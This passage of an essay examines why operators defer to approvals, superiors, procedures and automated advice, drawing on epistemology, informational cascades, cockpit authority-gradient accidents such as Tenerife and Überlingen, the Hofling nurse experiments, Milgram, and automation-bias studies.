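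The two sides differ more when the operator has a doubt but doesn't know what the reviewer saw. If the nurse treats the pharmacist's approval as replacing her own reasons, the heap of tablets no longer bears on what she should believe, and she has little cause to ask about it. On Lackey's view, the heap remains evidence, and the nurse has to decide how strong it is. Lackey also warns that people who rely entirely on an authority stop collecting evidence of their own and have little to guide them if they later reject the authority. In a hospital, the loss would affect more than the nurse, because she may be the only person able to collect that evidence.

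Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers, whose word is evidence and who should be able to explain it. In one of her examples, Matilda, an oncologist, returns from a day off to find that a competent colleague has read a patient's scans but has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda can know from this that the diagnosis is true, but thinks she should not flatly assert it to the patient, because she could not answer his questions. A nurse who has only a sign-off is in much the same position. She may be right to believe the dose is correct, but could not tell the boy's mother why it is so large.

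The dispute over pre-emption continues. Hexsel defends a narrower version that permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey argues that modified versions also face problems. The practical difference for operators would depend largely on which cases Hexsel's version covers. If it permits disagreement whenever the authority lacked a relevant fact, operators would usually act the same way under either view.

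In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey rejects both always adding an authority's reasons to your own and always replacing your own with the authority's. Adding fails, for example, if the operator and the reviewer both worry about a dose because they misread the same smudged figure, since their agreement is not two separate pieces of evidence. Weighing by Bayes' rule can handle such cases, as long as the likelihood ratios account for the shared source. Bayes' rule also gives nearly the same result as pre-emption where pre-emption is most plausible. If a reviewer catches 999 out of 1,000 faults of some kind, a pass lowers the odds of such a fault a thousandfold, and very few doubts could outweigh that.

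### When several people have approved

Operators often see more than one approval on a recommendation. Several approvals are much stronger evidence than one if each reviewer judged the recommendation separately, but the extra approvals may add almost nothing if the later reviewers could see what the earlier ones had decided.

Economists worked out why in two papers in 1992. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. General opinion gives A a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the person whose hint favours A chooses first and picks A. The second person infers that the first had a hint for A, which cancels out their own hint for B, so they follow general opinion and also choose A. They would have chosen A with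 either hint, so the third person learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. All 100 end up in A, although their hints taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. A cascade occurs when it is best for a person who has seen what others did to do the same, whatever that person's own information suggests. People in a cascade need not be lazy or afraid to stand out. In one example, a referee who learns that another journal has rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, since no referee can assess quality perfectly, and a third referee who learns of both rejections should lean further.

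The same reasoning applies to approvals. Suppose a proposal is as likely to be good as bad, and each reviewer's own judgement of such proposals is correct 75% of the time. Each independent approval triples the odds that the proposal is good, so two make the odds nine to one. If a third reviewer sees those approvals but privately thinks the proposal is bad, the odds fall to three to one, still in favour, so the third reviewer approves it anyway. Since the third reviewer would have approved either way, this approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does every approval after it. With 12 approvals on the form, the odds are still nine to one. An operator who took them for 12 independent judgements would put the odds above 500,000 to one.

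In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that, on average, fewer than four people act on their own information before a cascade begins, even when that information is very poor. Cascades can settle on the wrong answer. In the 1992 paper's version, where undecided people toss a coin, a long line of people who are each right 75% of the time on their own ends up in the correct cascade about 81% of the time.

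In a cascade, later reviewers have their own evidence but sensibly set it aside, so an organisation could recover that evidence by hiding the earlier verdicts from them. Independent reviews would all fail in the same way if the reviewers shared a blind spot, because none of them would have the evidence. Both problems can occur at once, and the operator sees the same row of approvals in either case.

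These models assume that people see what others decided but not why. If each person could also see the information behind the earlier decisions, the evidence would build up, and people far enough down the line would almost certainly get the answer right. A sign-off usually records only the decision, which is the condition that lets cascades form.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on the information of so few people. In the 1992 paper, a public hint weaker than any one person's private information can be enough to make people think for themselves again. A better-informed person late in the line can also break a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that society may therefore do better if the least-informed people decide first, though they find it hard to see how that order would arise on its own. An operator who comes after several distant reviewers is often the better-informed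 person late in the line, at least about conditions on site. But this helps only if the operator acts on that information. In Banerjee's model, a person who joins the herd deprives everyone further back of useful information. An operator who silently carries out a doubtful procedure does the same to the next shift, who see only that a colleague went ahead.

The next shift may also see how earlier restarts turned out, which the simplest cascade models leave out. Fifty uneventful restarts are better evidence than 50 signatures, because a bad procedure would probably have caused trouble by then. But they are evidence only about the conditions at the time, so if all 50 happened before the payroll database moved, they don't show whether a restart now would endanger the payroll.

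## Why do people go along with a superior or a procedure they doubt?

An operator can use Bayes' rule to work out how much an approval is worth as evidence, but the rule doesn't account for pressure from a superior who is waiting for the job to start. Rank, habit and fear of trouble all push people towards going ahead, though none of them makes a recommendation safer. Much of the research comes from airline cockpits, where voice recorders preserve what crews said before an accident. Unlike the reviewers described so far, a captain sits beside the first officer and sees the same instruments, so cockpit studies mainly show how rank affects what people do with their doubts. People who give telephone orders in hospitals or instructions from air traffic control are more like those reviewers, because they cannot see what the operator sees.

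### The authority gradient

In the 1970s Elwyn Edwards, a British specialist in human factors, described a *trans-cockpit authority gradient* between the two pilots. Later writers usually trace the idea to *Stress and the Airline Pilot*, his 1975 paper to the British Airline Pilots Association. The junior pilot keeps quiet if the gradient is too steep, and it may be unclear who is in charge if it is too shallow.

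A superior can also defer to a subordinate. In December 1990 a DC-9 taxied without clearance onto an active runway in Detroit, where a Boeing 727 struck it during takeoff. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) partly blamed a "virtual reversal of roles" between the DC-9's pilots, according to its 1994 study, *A review of flightcrew-involved, major accidents of U.S. air carriers*.

The usual example of a steep authority gradient is the collision at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. A KLM Boeing 747 and a Pan Am 747 were on the same runway in fog. The KLM captain was a senior instructor who had recently examined the first officer for his 747 qualification. When the captain first opened the throttles, the first officer pointed out that they had no clearance, and the captain stopped and told him to ask for it. The controller then gave them the route to fly after takeoff, but not permission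 to take off. The captain started down the runway while the first officer was still reading the route back, and this time the first officer did not tell him to stop. The flight engineer, who had heard the radio traffic, asked whether the Pan Am aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain emphatically said yes, and seconds later the aircraft collided, killing 583 people.

Becker and Ayton (2024) report in *Effects of flight crew role assignment on aviation accidents and incidents* that the investigation listed a steep authority gradient as a contributing factor, because the captain had suppressed his crew's concerns. The flight engineer was also deferring to someone who didn't know the crucial fact. The captain could not see the Pan Am aircraft through the fog either, so his answer showed only that he was confident.

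### Unchallenged errors in accident records

For its 1994 study, the NTSB reviewed 36 accidents and one incident between 1978 and 1990 in which it had held the crew at least partly responsible. It identified 302 errors, of which 232 were a pilot's own mistakes, such as skipping a checklist. The other 70 were failures by a second crew member to notice or challenge such a mistake, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 cases. First officers accounted for 54 of the 70. Most of the unchallenged mistakes were serious, since the board had named 53 of them as causes of the accident and another 12 as contributing to it.

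The board recorded a failure to challenge for 11 of the 73 procedural mistakes, but for 28 of the 51 poor tactical decisions, nearly all of which were the captain's. It suggested that a first officer can point out a forgotten switch without much risk of an argument, whereas questioning a decision may look like an attack on the captain's authority. In 20 of the 28 unchallenged decisions, the mistake was a failure to act, such as not abandoning a bad approach. There is no obvious moment to object to a failure to act, so a first officer may wait in the hope that the captain will act.

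The records could not show whether a silent crew member had seen the mistake and said nothing or had missed it, and only the first would be deference. The study also left out flights on which a first officer spoke up and prevented an accident, so it does not show how often first officers challenge captains. Inexperience and unfamiliarity may also have contributed. Just over half of the first officers were in their first year in the job, and in 11 of the 15 cases with the relevant information, the two pilots were on their first day of flying together.

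The captain was flying in 30 of the 37 cases, although pilots commonly take turns, so about half would be expected. Becker and Ayton looked for the same imbalance in 841 accidents and serious incidents from 2000 to 2020, by which time airlines were training crews in teamwork. They still found significantly more events, and more deaths, with the captain flying, and the imbalance grew over the period.

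Rank is only one possible reason. A captain who is flying has less attention left for judging the situation, and the first officer who is watching is usually less experienced. Captains must also fly the plane themselves at a few difficult airports and in some poor weather. But the NTSB found that the captain was flying in 13 of the 15 accidents it thought were least affected by how crews divided the work.

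Becker and Ayton also describe a simulator study by Behrend and Dehais that better separates rank from skill. The researchers gave 62 airline pilots a landing with a tailwind that required a go-around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Only about half did so. Captains and first officers who were flying did not differ significantly, but among those monitoring the other pilot, captains called for a go-around significantly more often. If first officers had merely been worse at judging the wind, they should also have done worse when flying. With so few pilots, however, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference in skill.

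The first officers' reluctance is striking because they can stop a landing without the captain's agreement. Once either pilot calls for a go-around, the crew must carry it out, according to The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach*.

### Watching a captain fail

In *Study of Simulated Airline Pilot Incapacitation* (1971), Harper, Kidera and Cullen of United Airlines had captains in a simulator pretend, without the first officers' knowledge, to become subtly incapacitated during the final approach in poor weather. In about a quarter of the trials, the simulated aircraft hit the ground because the first officer did not take over.

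Deference probably explains only some of those crashes. A captain who sits upright and lets the aircraft sink is harder to recognise as incapacitated than one who collapses, and may just seem to be flying badly. Some first officers may have understood too late, while others may have understood but had no rehearsed way to take control from a superior. The *Manual of Civil Aviation Medicine* describes a much larger exercise, reported in 1984, in which a British airline simulated more than 1,300 subtle incapacitations during routine checks. According to the manual, training can virtually eliminate the danger from a physically incapacitated pilot when there are two or more pilots, which suggests that lack of preparation was a large part of the problem.

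Robert Besco, a retired American Airlines captain and a psychologist, wrote in *Subtle Incapacitation Of Pilots* (Besco, 1990) that a captain who wants the controls says "I've got it" and everyone understands, but copilots had no accepted phrase for taking them from a captain. He also quoted a mock code of ethics that circulated among copilots at one airline. It advised them to speak very softly to the captain, who "may not always be right but he is always the Captain".

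The same difficulty arose in August 2011, when First Air flight 6560 flew into a hill near Resolute Bay in northern Canada, killing 12 of the 15 people on board. The relatively inexperienced first officer had noticed the aircraft drifting off course, according to *Are there two pilots in the cockpit?* (2018). A passage apparently from the accident report, posted on a pilots' forum under the title *The company’s two-communication rule in the FOM*, describes his problem as deciding how far to let the aircraft deviate before taking control. It refers to earlier cases in which a first officer gave a warning but left the captain flying. Every airline involved had some version of a rule on when a pilot should take over from an unresponsive colleague. The passage suggests that subtle incapacitation was hard to recognise, the rules were ambiguous, and first officers were reluctant to take so drastic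 a step.

### A captain who always wants to land

Fabre and colleagues (2022) examined a milder influence in *Hierarchy in the cockpit*. They asked student pilots who had almost finished training whether to continue or abandon a series of landings, first alone and then with a captain. According to Psych Safety's summary of the experiment, *Hierarchy in the Cockpit*, the study used 17 students and 50 landing scenarios at four levels of risk. The captain, a professional Airbus A380 pilot, met the students in uniform to emphasise the difference in status. He followed a script that had him choose to land in all but the most extreme scenarios.

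Each student made two decisions in the captain's company, one before learning his choice and one after. In moderately risky scenarios, students became more willing to land once the captain was beside them, even before they knew his choice. The researchers think the students were trying to look competent. In highly risky scenarios, students became more willing to land after learning that he had chosen to. They also took longer to decide when they opposed him than when they went along with him.

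The second effect was larger in students who rated the captain as more authoritative. Its correlation with how trustworthy they found him was only 0.11, but with 17 students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6 by the usual approximation. That range is too wide to support Psych Safety's conclusion that trust explained nothing. Every student decided alone first, so practice may have made some of them bolder by the time the captain arrived.

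Submission alone does not easily explain why most of the students insisted at least once on landing in the most extreme scenarios, even though the captain had called for a go-around. The researchers suspect that these students overestimated their own skill. The students had almost no real flying experience, and their captain was far more imposing than those most first officers will meet, so the results probably show the upper end of how much rank can influence people.

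### Two telephone orders

The best-known hospital experiment on this subject also used a stranger's authority. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, Charles Hofling and colleagues had a "Dr Smith", whom none of the nurses had met, telephone 22 nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of the drug Astroten, although the label gave a maximum daily dose of 10. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. Hospital rules forbade giving medicine on a telephone order, and Astroten was not on the ward's list of approved drugs. The pills were harmless, and a hidden observer stopped each nurse before any patient received one.

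Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose, but interviews with those 21 showed that about half had not noticed it was too high. Only the other ten or so, who noticed the overdose and went ahead, could have been deferring in the sense used here. They said they had assumed that a dose ordered by a doctor must be safe.

Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 under conditions closer to ordinary hospital work, and the result was almost the reverse.

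| | Hofling and colleagues | Rank and Jacobson |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses telephoned | 22 | 18 |
| Name the caller gave | An unknown doctor | A doctor the nurses knew |
| Drug | Astroten, invented for the study | Valium |
| Colleagues to consult | None available | Freely available |
| Nurses ready to give the overdose | 21 | 2 |

Both samples are small, but chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart, running from about 77% to almost 100% for Hofling's nurses and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's.

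Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so their experiment could not show which one mattered. The doctor's name seems the least likely explanation, since people would presumably find it harder to refuse a doctor they know. Familiarity with the drug gave the nurses their own evidence, because a nurse who has given Valium many times knows what a normal dose is and what too much does. Hofling's nurses had only the label. Nurses could also consult a colleague, who might confirm that the dose was dangerous, and a nurse who then refused would not be standing alone against the doctor. JoVE, a publisher of science videos, attributes the result to the chance to discuss the order, but the experiment did not test that separately from knowledge of the drug.

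The Septra overdose had features of both experiments. The drug was an ordinary antibiotic, but the nurse was unfamiliar with its tablet form, and the colleague she might have consulted was busy.

Later studies fall between the two extremes. Simply Psychology describes a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020) in which 48 teams tried to resuscitate a child and an actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug. Twenty-four teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it when their members challenged each other poorly and the actor behaved more hierarchically, though these were only associations. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, by Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), 59 students watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight of them challenged the actor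 directly. No one ordered the students to do anything harmful, so this experiment measured whether they spoke up, not whether they complied.

People are poor at predicting how they would behave. When Hofling's team described the telephone order to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse. The size of the gap between prediction and behavior is uncertain, because most of the 33 were students, they worked at a different hospital, and nobody was on the telephone waiting for an answer. A manager should still be wary of relying on staff who say they would refuse a dangerous order.

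### Is it obedience?

The best-known explanation comes from Stanley Milgram, whose volunteers thought they were giving electric shocks to a man who made mistakes in a memory test. In the standard version, every volunteer went to at least 300 volts and 65% went to the maximum of 450, according to *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*. Milgram thought obedient people enter an *agentic state*, in which they see themselves as carrying out another person's wishes and no longer feel responsible for the result.

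*Towards the Zero Accident Goal* (Tarnow, 2000) likens cockpit errors to the errors in Milgram's experiments and argues that better monitoring and challenging of captains might prevent up to 20% of all aircraft accidents. That upper estimate is very high, because the NTSB held crews at least partly responsible for 42% of US airline accidents from 1978 to 1990, and 20% of all accidents would equal almost half of that share. It is also hard to know how much of the reduction would come from less obedience, since the NTSB could not distinguish first officers who noticed a problem and kept quiet from those who noticed nothing.

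Milgram's results also depended heavily on the set-up. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment, with 740 participants in total, and found that 43.6% gave the maximum shock. The rate varied with how directive, consistent and legitimate the experimenter seemed, whether other people urged disobedience, and how far away the experimenter was. These details should matter less if people generally stopped using their own judgement in front of an authority. *Shock Treatment* presents Milgram's own findings as the strongest evidence against the agentic state.

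Responsibility may still play a part. JoVE cites a study by Krackow and Blass (1995) in which nurses who refused a doctor's order felt more personally responsible than nurses who complied. But nobody asked Hofling's nurses whether they felt responsible. Those who had noticed the dose said they thought the doctor knew best. That is a judgement about expertise, and it is usually correct.

### Status, fear and hinting

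Another explanation is that people assume a higher-ranking person is more competent. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998) tested this with student aviators, according to Psych Safety's *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*. The students read identical biographies of two people, one labelled a pilot and the other a copilot. They rated the pilot higher on competence, intelligence, leadership, verbal ability and even teaching ability, which has little to do with flying. The students were judging people on paper, so the experiment shows that a title can change opinions of someone, but it didn't measure how much a title changes behaviour in a cockpit.

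A job title can influence people even when they know the person doesn't hold it. In *Facing hierarchy*, researchers in Ottawa put trainee doctors through an obstetric simulation in which a supervising physician backed a wrong decision. A more senior trainee whom the participants knew played the supervisor, but they still described a palpable hierarchy. One explained that you go along with supervisors because they have the clinical experience behind them. Another said that the supervisor was staff, while the participant was only in training. But the trainees knew they were taking part in an exercise and may have been playing roles themselves.

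Fear of punishment is harder to measure, because most of the evidence is what people say about their workplaces. Hofling's nurses said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Besco argued that the threat of reprisals from immediate superiors silences junior pilots unless top management backs them. He cited an American Airlines rule, more than 25 years old by 1990, that required first officers to tell the captain whenever they thought the aircraft was in danger, however often the captain ignored them. The captain could reject the advice but could not order the first officer to stop giving it. The airline probably would not have needed this rule if junior pilots had felt free to speak.

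People may also worry about looking foolish. Violato, King and Bulut (2020) surveyed students in ten health disciplines for *A multi-method exploratory study of health professional students’ experiences with compliance behaviours* and found that a wish to make a good impression influenced their compliance. Fabre's student pilots took more risks before they knew what the captain wanted. They had no order to obey or opinion to contradict yet, so a wish to impress him fits their behavior better than fear or obedience.

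People can also express a doubt too indirectly for a superior to notice it. In *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication* (1999), Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked airline pilots what they would say to a colleague in situations that called for action. Captains tended to choose commands, while first officers addressing a captain tended to choose hints. For example, a captain might order a turn to avoid a storm, while a first officer might remark that the weather ahead looked bad. The pilots were responding to written scenarios, but cockpit recordings contain similar hints.

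The first officer of the Air Florida jet that crashed in Washington in January 1982 thought the instrument readings looked wrong during takeoff. He asked the captain, "that don't seem right, does it?" The captain assured him that all was well. The first officer disagreed, then said that maybe it was right after all. Ice had caused the engine instruments to read too high, and the aircraft did not have enough power to stay in the air. A first officer who hints at a problem relieves some of his own unease, but the captain can treat the hint as small talk.

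Psych Safety points out that a first officer who hints to a captain will speak firmly to someone of lower rank, so shyness does not explain the hinting well. Hinting is better understood as a result of status or fear than as a competing explanation. It also makes the NTSB's figures harder to interpret, because a hint that nobody acts on can look much like silence.

The evidence favours status, and the expectation that a senior person knows more, over blind obedience as the explanation. That expectation would explain why Hofling's nurses, who knew nothing about Astroten, went ahead, while nurses who knew Valium did not. It also fits the NTSB's finding that crews challenged procedural slips more readily than decisions, since a first officer can be sure that a switch is in the wrong position but may think the captain has a reason for continuing an approach. Fear probably matters most once people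 are fairly sure that something is wrong, because they can no longer justify silence by giving the senior person the benefit of the doubt. None of the experiments tested these explanations against each other, and *Hierarchical Pressure In The Cockpit* (2020) noted that few studies had examined captains' influence on first officers' decisions.

### Written procedures as an authority

An operator can also defer to a procedure. Managers and investigators can punish people for ignoring it, and because it is usually the work of several experts, operators assume, as they do with a superior, that whoever wrote it had a reason.

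Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, described a *double bind* in *Failure to Adapt or Adaptations That Fail* (2003). If an operator follows a procedure that does not fit the circumstances and an accident results, people will blame the operator for being inflexible, but if the operator departs from the procedure and that goes wrong, they will blame the operator for breaking the rules. The operator has to choose before knowing the outcome, often without enough information to tell whether the procedure fits.

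One of Dekker's examples is Swissair flight 111, which caught fire on its way from New York to Geneva in September 1998. The first officer suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early so that they could land. The captain wanted to work through the smoke checklists and asked him not to descend too fast. The aircraft crashed off Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators calculated that the crew could not have reached the airport in time even if they had started down at once. If the captain had agreed to the first officer's plan and the aircraft had crashed during a hurried descent, people might well have criticised the crew for abandoning the checklist.

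In *Cognitive Work Analysis* (1999), Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied control rooms, tells a story about the double bind that does not involve an accident. Nuclear operators being tested in a simulator saw that the written procedures did not suit the situation. They departed from them and brought the plant under control, but their examiners marked them down for not complying. In a later test, the operators followed the procedures to the letter even where they did not fit, and the examiners marked them down for "malicious procedural compliance".

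The examiners evidently wanted operators to follow the procedures when they worked and depart from them when they did not. This is a reasonable wish, but it gives operators no way to tell when a procedure will work. It also makes operators responsible for fixing a mismatch that may arise because the procedure reflects work as imagined by people who never tried it on the equipment. An operator who expects blame either way may sensibly follow a procedure without believing it is right, because a signed procedure offers some defence at an inquiry, unlike a private judgement.

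Nurses are in a similar position, usually with a doctor as the authority. Statistics Canada notes that nurses are trained to take responsibility for any failure to give the right drug in the right dose, even when the error comes from following a doctor's inappropriate order. Hofling's nurses had to weigh that duty against doctors' resentment of refusals. They also broke a written rule to obey the caller, so people do not always put a written procedure above a spoken order. The nurses said that telephone orders were common, and a rule that staff regularly break gives them little reason to refuse another request.

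### Überlingen: two authorities in conflict

The 2002 mid-air collision near Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows how dangerous it can be when operators receive two instructions and have no clear rule for choosing between them. On the night of 1 July, a Russian Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and some of his equipment was down for maintenance. He noticed the conflict late, and about 43 seconds before the collision he told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

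Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which detects nearby aircraft and issues instructions to climb or descend. When two aircraft with the system are on a collision course, their units coordinate so that one crew goes up and the other down. Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, the Tupolev's crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and the Boeing's crew received one to descend.

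The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS had issued an instruction to climb. A senior colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot questioned the descent. The controller, who had received no reply, then repeated his instruction more urgently, and the crew kept descending. Shortly before the collision, the copilot again pointed out the instruction to climb. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

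The controller did not know that the Tupolev's crew had a TCAS command to climb, because his screen did not show TCAS commands and the crew did not tell him. The Boeing's crew did report that they were descending on a TCAS command, but he did not take in the message. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. His repeated instruction to descend must have sounded like confirmation from somebody who had looked again. But he gave it without knowing about the climb command that made it dangerous, so it was hardly any evidence that descending was safer than climbing.

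The Tupolev's crew had reasons beyond simple obedience to follow the controller. Germany's accident investigation bureau found in its 2004 report that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described following the controller's instructions as among the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew had good reason to think the controller had the better view, as he normally would. They were already descending when TCAS told them to climb, and had only seconds to work out why the two instructions differed.

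A Japan Airlines captain had made the same choice before them. In January 2001, two of the airline's aircraft nearly collided after a controller confused their flight numbers. The captain of one followed the controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS alert to climb. About 100 people were hurt when he dived to avoid the other aircraft.

After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if a controller tells them the opposite. In the last half-minute before a possible collision, the two TCAS units have exchanged information about which aircraft will climb, and the controller may not know that they have issued a command.

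## Why do people accept automated advice against their own evidence?

Pilots have good reason to follow TCAS when a controller contradicts it. But people also often follow other automated advice when it is wrong and an instrument beside it is right. Fear of a superior cannot explain this, since a computer has no rank and cannot punish anyone. People might defer because they think the computer knows better than they do, which they can believe of a machine as easily as of a captain.

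### Two kinds of error, and complacency

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues traced automation bias to people using automated cues instead of actively looking for information. This can lead to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is doing something wrong because automated advice called for it, such as shutting down a healthy engine on a computer's instruction. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the automated aid did not point it out. For example, a pilot on autopilot may not notice that the aircraft has drifted from its planned altitude if no alert sounds, even though the altimeter shows the change.

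Neither counts as automation bias unless the person had access to evidence against the computer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) adds that someone with the expertise expected in the job must be able to recognise the evidence as contradictory. The Septra overdose is a borderline case by that test, because the nurse could see 38½ tablets but had never given the drug in that form.

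*Complacency* means monitoring an automated system too little. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people miss when a job is automated and when they do it by hand. An operator who stops looking at the gauges is complacent even when the aid works perfectly, but makes an omission error only when the aid misses something. Complacency can also lead to commission errors, because someone who never checks the aid's instructions will follow the bad ones too. Other people do check, see that the instruments contradict the computer, and follow the computer anyway. Only they can be deferring, because someone who never looked has no doubt to set aside.

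### The pilot and student experiments

In a 1992 study, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of those pilots shut it down, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist.

In the 1998 study, pilots of aircraft with computerised displays flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. One event was a false engine-fire warning, and pilots made a commission error if they shut the engine down. The researchers held some pilots accountable for their performance to make them more careful, but this had no significant effect. Mosier and colleagues did find that pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and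 conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

Some of the pilots also "remembered" cues that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. This makes it hard to learn afterwards whether a person looked at the evidence. A pilot may sincerely recall confirming a fire on other instruments that showed no sign of one, so an investigator who relies on that memory could mistake a failure to check for a misreading.

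*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty undergraduates each made eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

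The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the other instruments were always accurate. A student who noticed a contradiction therefore had no reason to trust the aid over the instruments.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
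|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the results should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. The published abstract says that students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the events the aid missed but not for the total score. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 events where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable aid, they would have scored lower than students without one once it failed on more than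 about one event in five.

### Attention and trust

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, two human-factors researchers, argued in 2010 that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on how people allocate attention. An operator cannot watch everything, and checking an aid that has worked well so far seems less useful than doing other tasks, so the operator checks it less. The aid is usually right, which makes checking seem even less worthwhile. When the aid does fail, the operator is no longer watching the instruments that would reveal the failure. In this account, the over-trust behind these errors can be unconscious.

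The student experiment fits part of this account. Students who felt they could hand over responsibility to the aid made more commission errors, with a correlation of 0.66. But skipping gauge checks did not seem to free attention for other work. Students with the aid followed the moving target no better than those without it, and they rated the work as just as difficult. They may have saved some effort without noticing, or the aid's messages may have taken up the attention it was supposed to free.

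Automation bias does not require competing tasks either. In a 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, Lyell and Coiera found it in people who had only one task, such as looking for cancer on a scan. They put more weight on how hard it was to verify the computer's advice. A nurse can compare a dose with a label in seconds, but a doctor verifying a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the work the software was supposed to save.

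The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated its reliability. In a questionnaire after the flights, they put its reliability at about 82%, both for announcing events and for giving correct instructions, when the true figure for each was 94%. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the trust explanation, which is that people think machines are more reliable than they are.

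Beliefs about machines seem to matter more when the contrary evidence is in plain view. Skitka and her colleagues found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers make better decisions. In their earlier work, where people could easily see all the relevant data, such beliefs strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer's advice that contradicted the data. This difference is plausible because when someone has to look for a gauge reading, the outcome depends mainly on whether they look, but if the reading is already in front of them, it depends on which source they believe. The tablets in the Septra case were in plain view, so the nurse's trust in the hospital's systems probably mattered more than any lapse of attention.

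People do not always adjust their trust sensibly when they learn more about a machine. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that most people expected an automated aid to do much better than a human assistant at the same task. People trusted the aid more when told why it might make mistakes, even though they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did. An explanation can evidently make a failure seem understandable and so less worrying.

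More recent research has identified further influences but has not settled which is most important. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They confirmed some older findings on trust and attention, and added people's knowledge of AI, their professional expertise and the effort needed to verify advice as influences. They also concluded that explaining an AI system's output often makes it more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate. Less experienced professionals who know little about AI seem especially likely to trust a poor explanation.

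The review selected studies of automation bias or over-reliance and excluded conference papers, where much research on people and AI appears. It is therefore a better guide to what affects automation bias than to how common that bias is compared with the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice.

Experience does not reliably protect people from over-relying on automation. In the 1998 pilot study, experienced pilots made more omission errors. Dratsch and colleagues reported in 2023 that wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced followed the suggestions most.

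### Who looked, and who never did

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the *weak* form, which they regard as a kind of negligence, people follow a computer without checking the available evidence. In the *strong* form, which they regard as deference, people have taken in contrary evidence and follow the computer anyway. The distinction is useful to operators because a nurse who never looks at the tablets needs a reason to look, while a nurse who looks and is troubled needs a way to act on the doubt.

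A 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues mostly concerns people who did not look at the evidence against the advice. They had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system, with and without computerised advice. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students with the advice looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistakes. The students in the flight experiment may not have looked at the gauges either, but the researchers recorded only their button presses, so some may have seen the gauges and followed the aid anyway.

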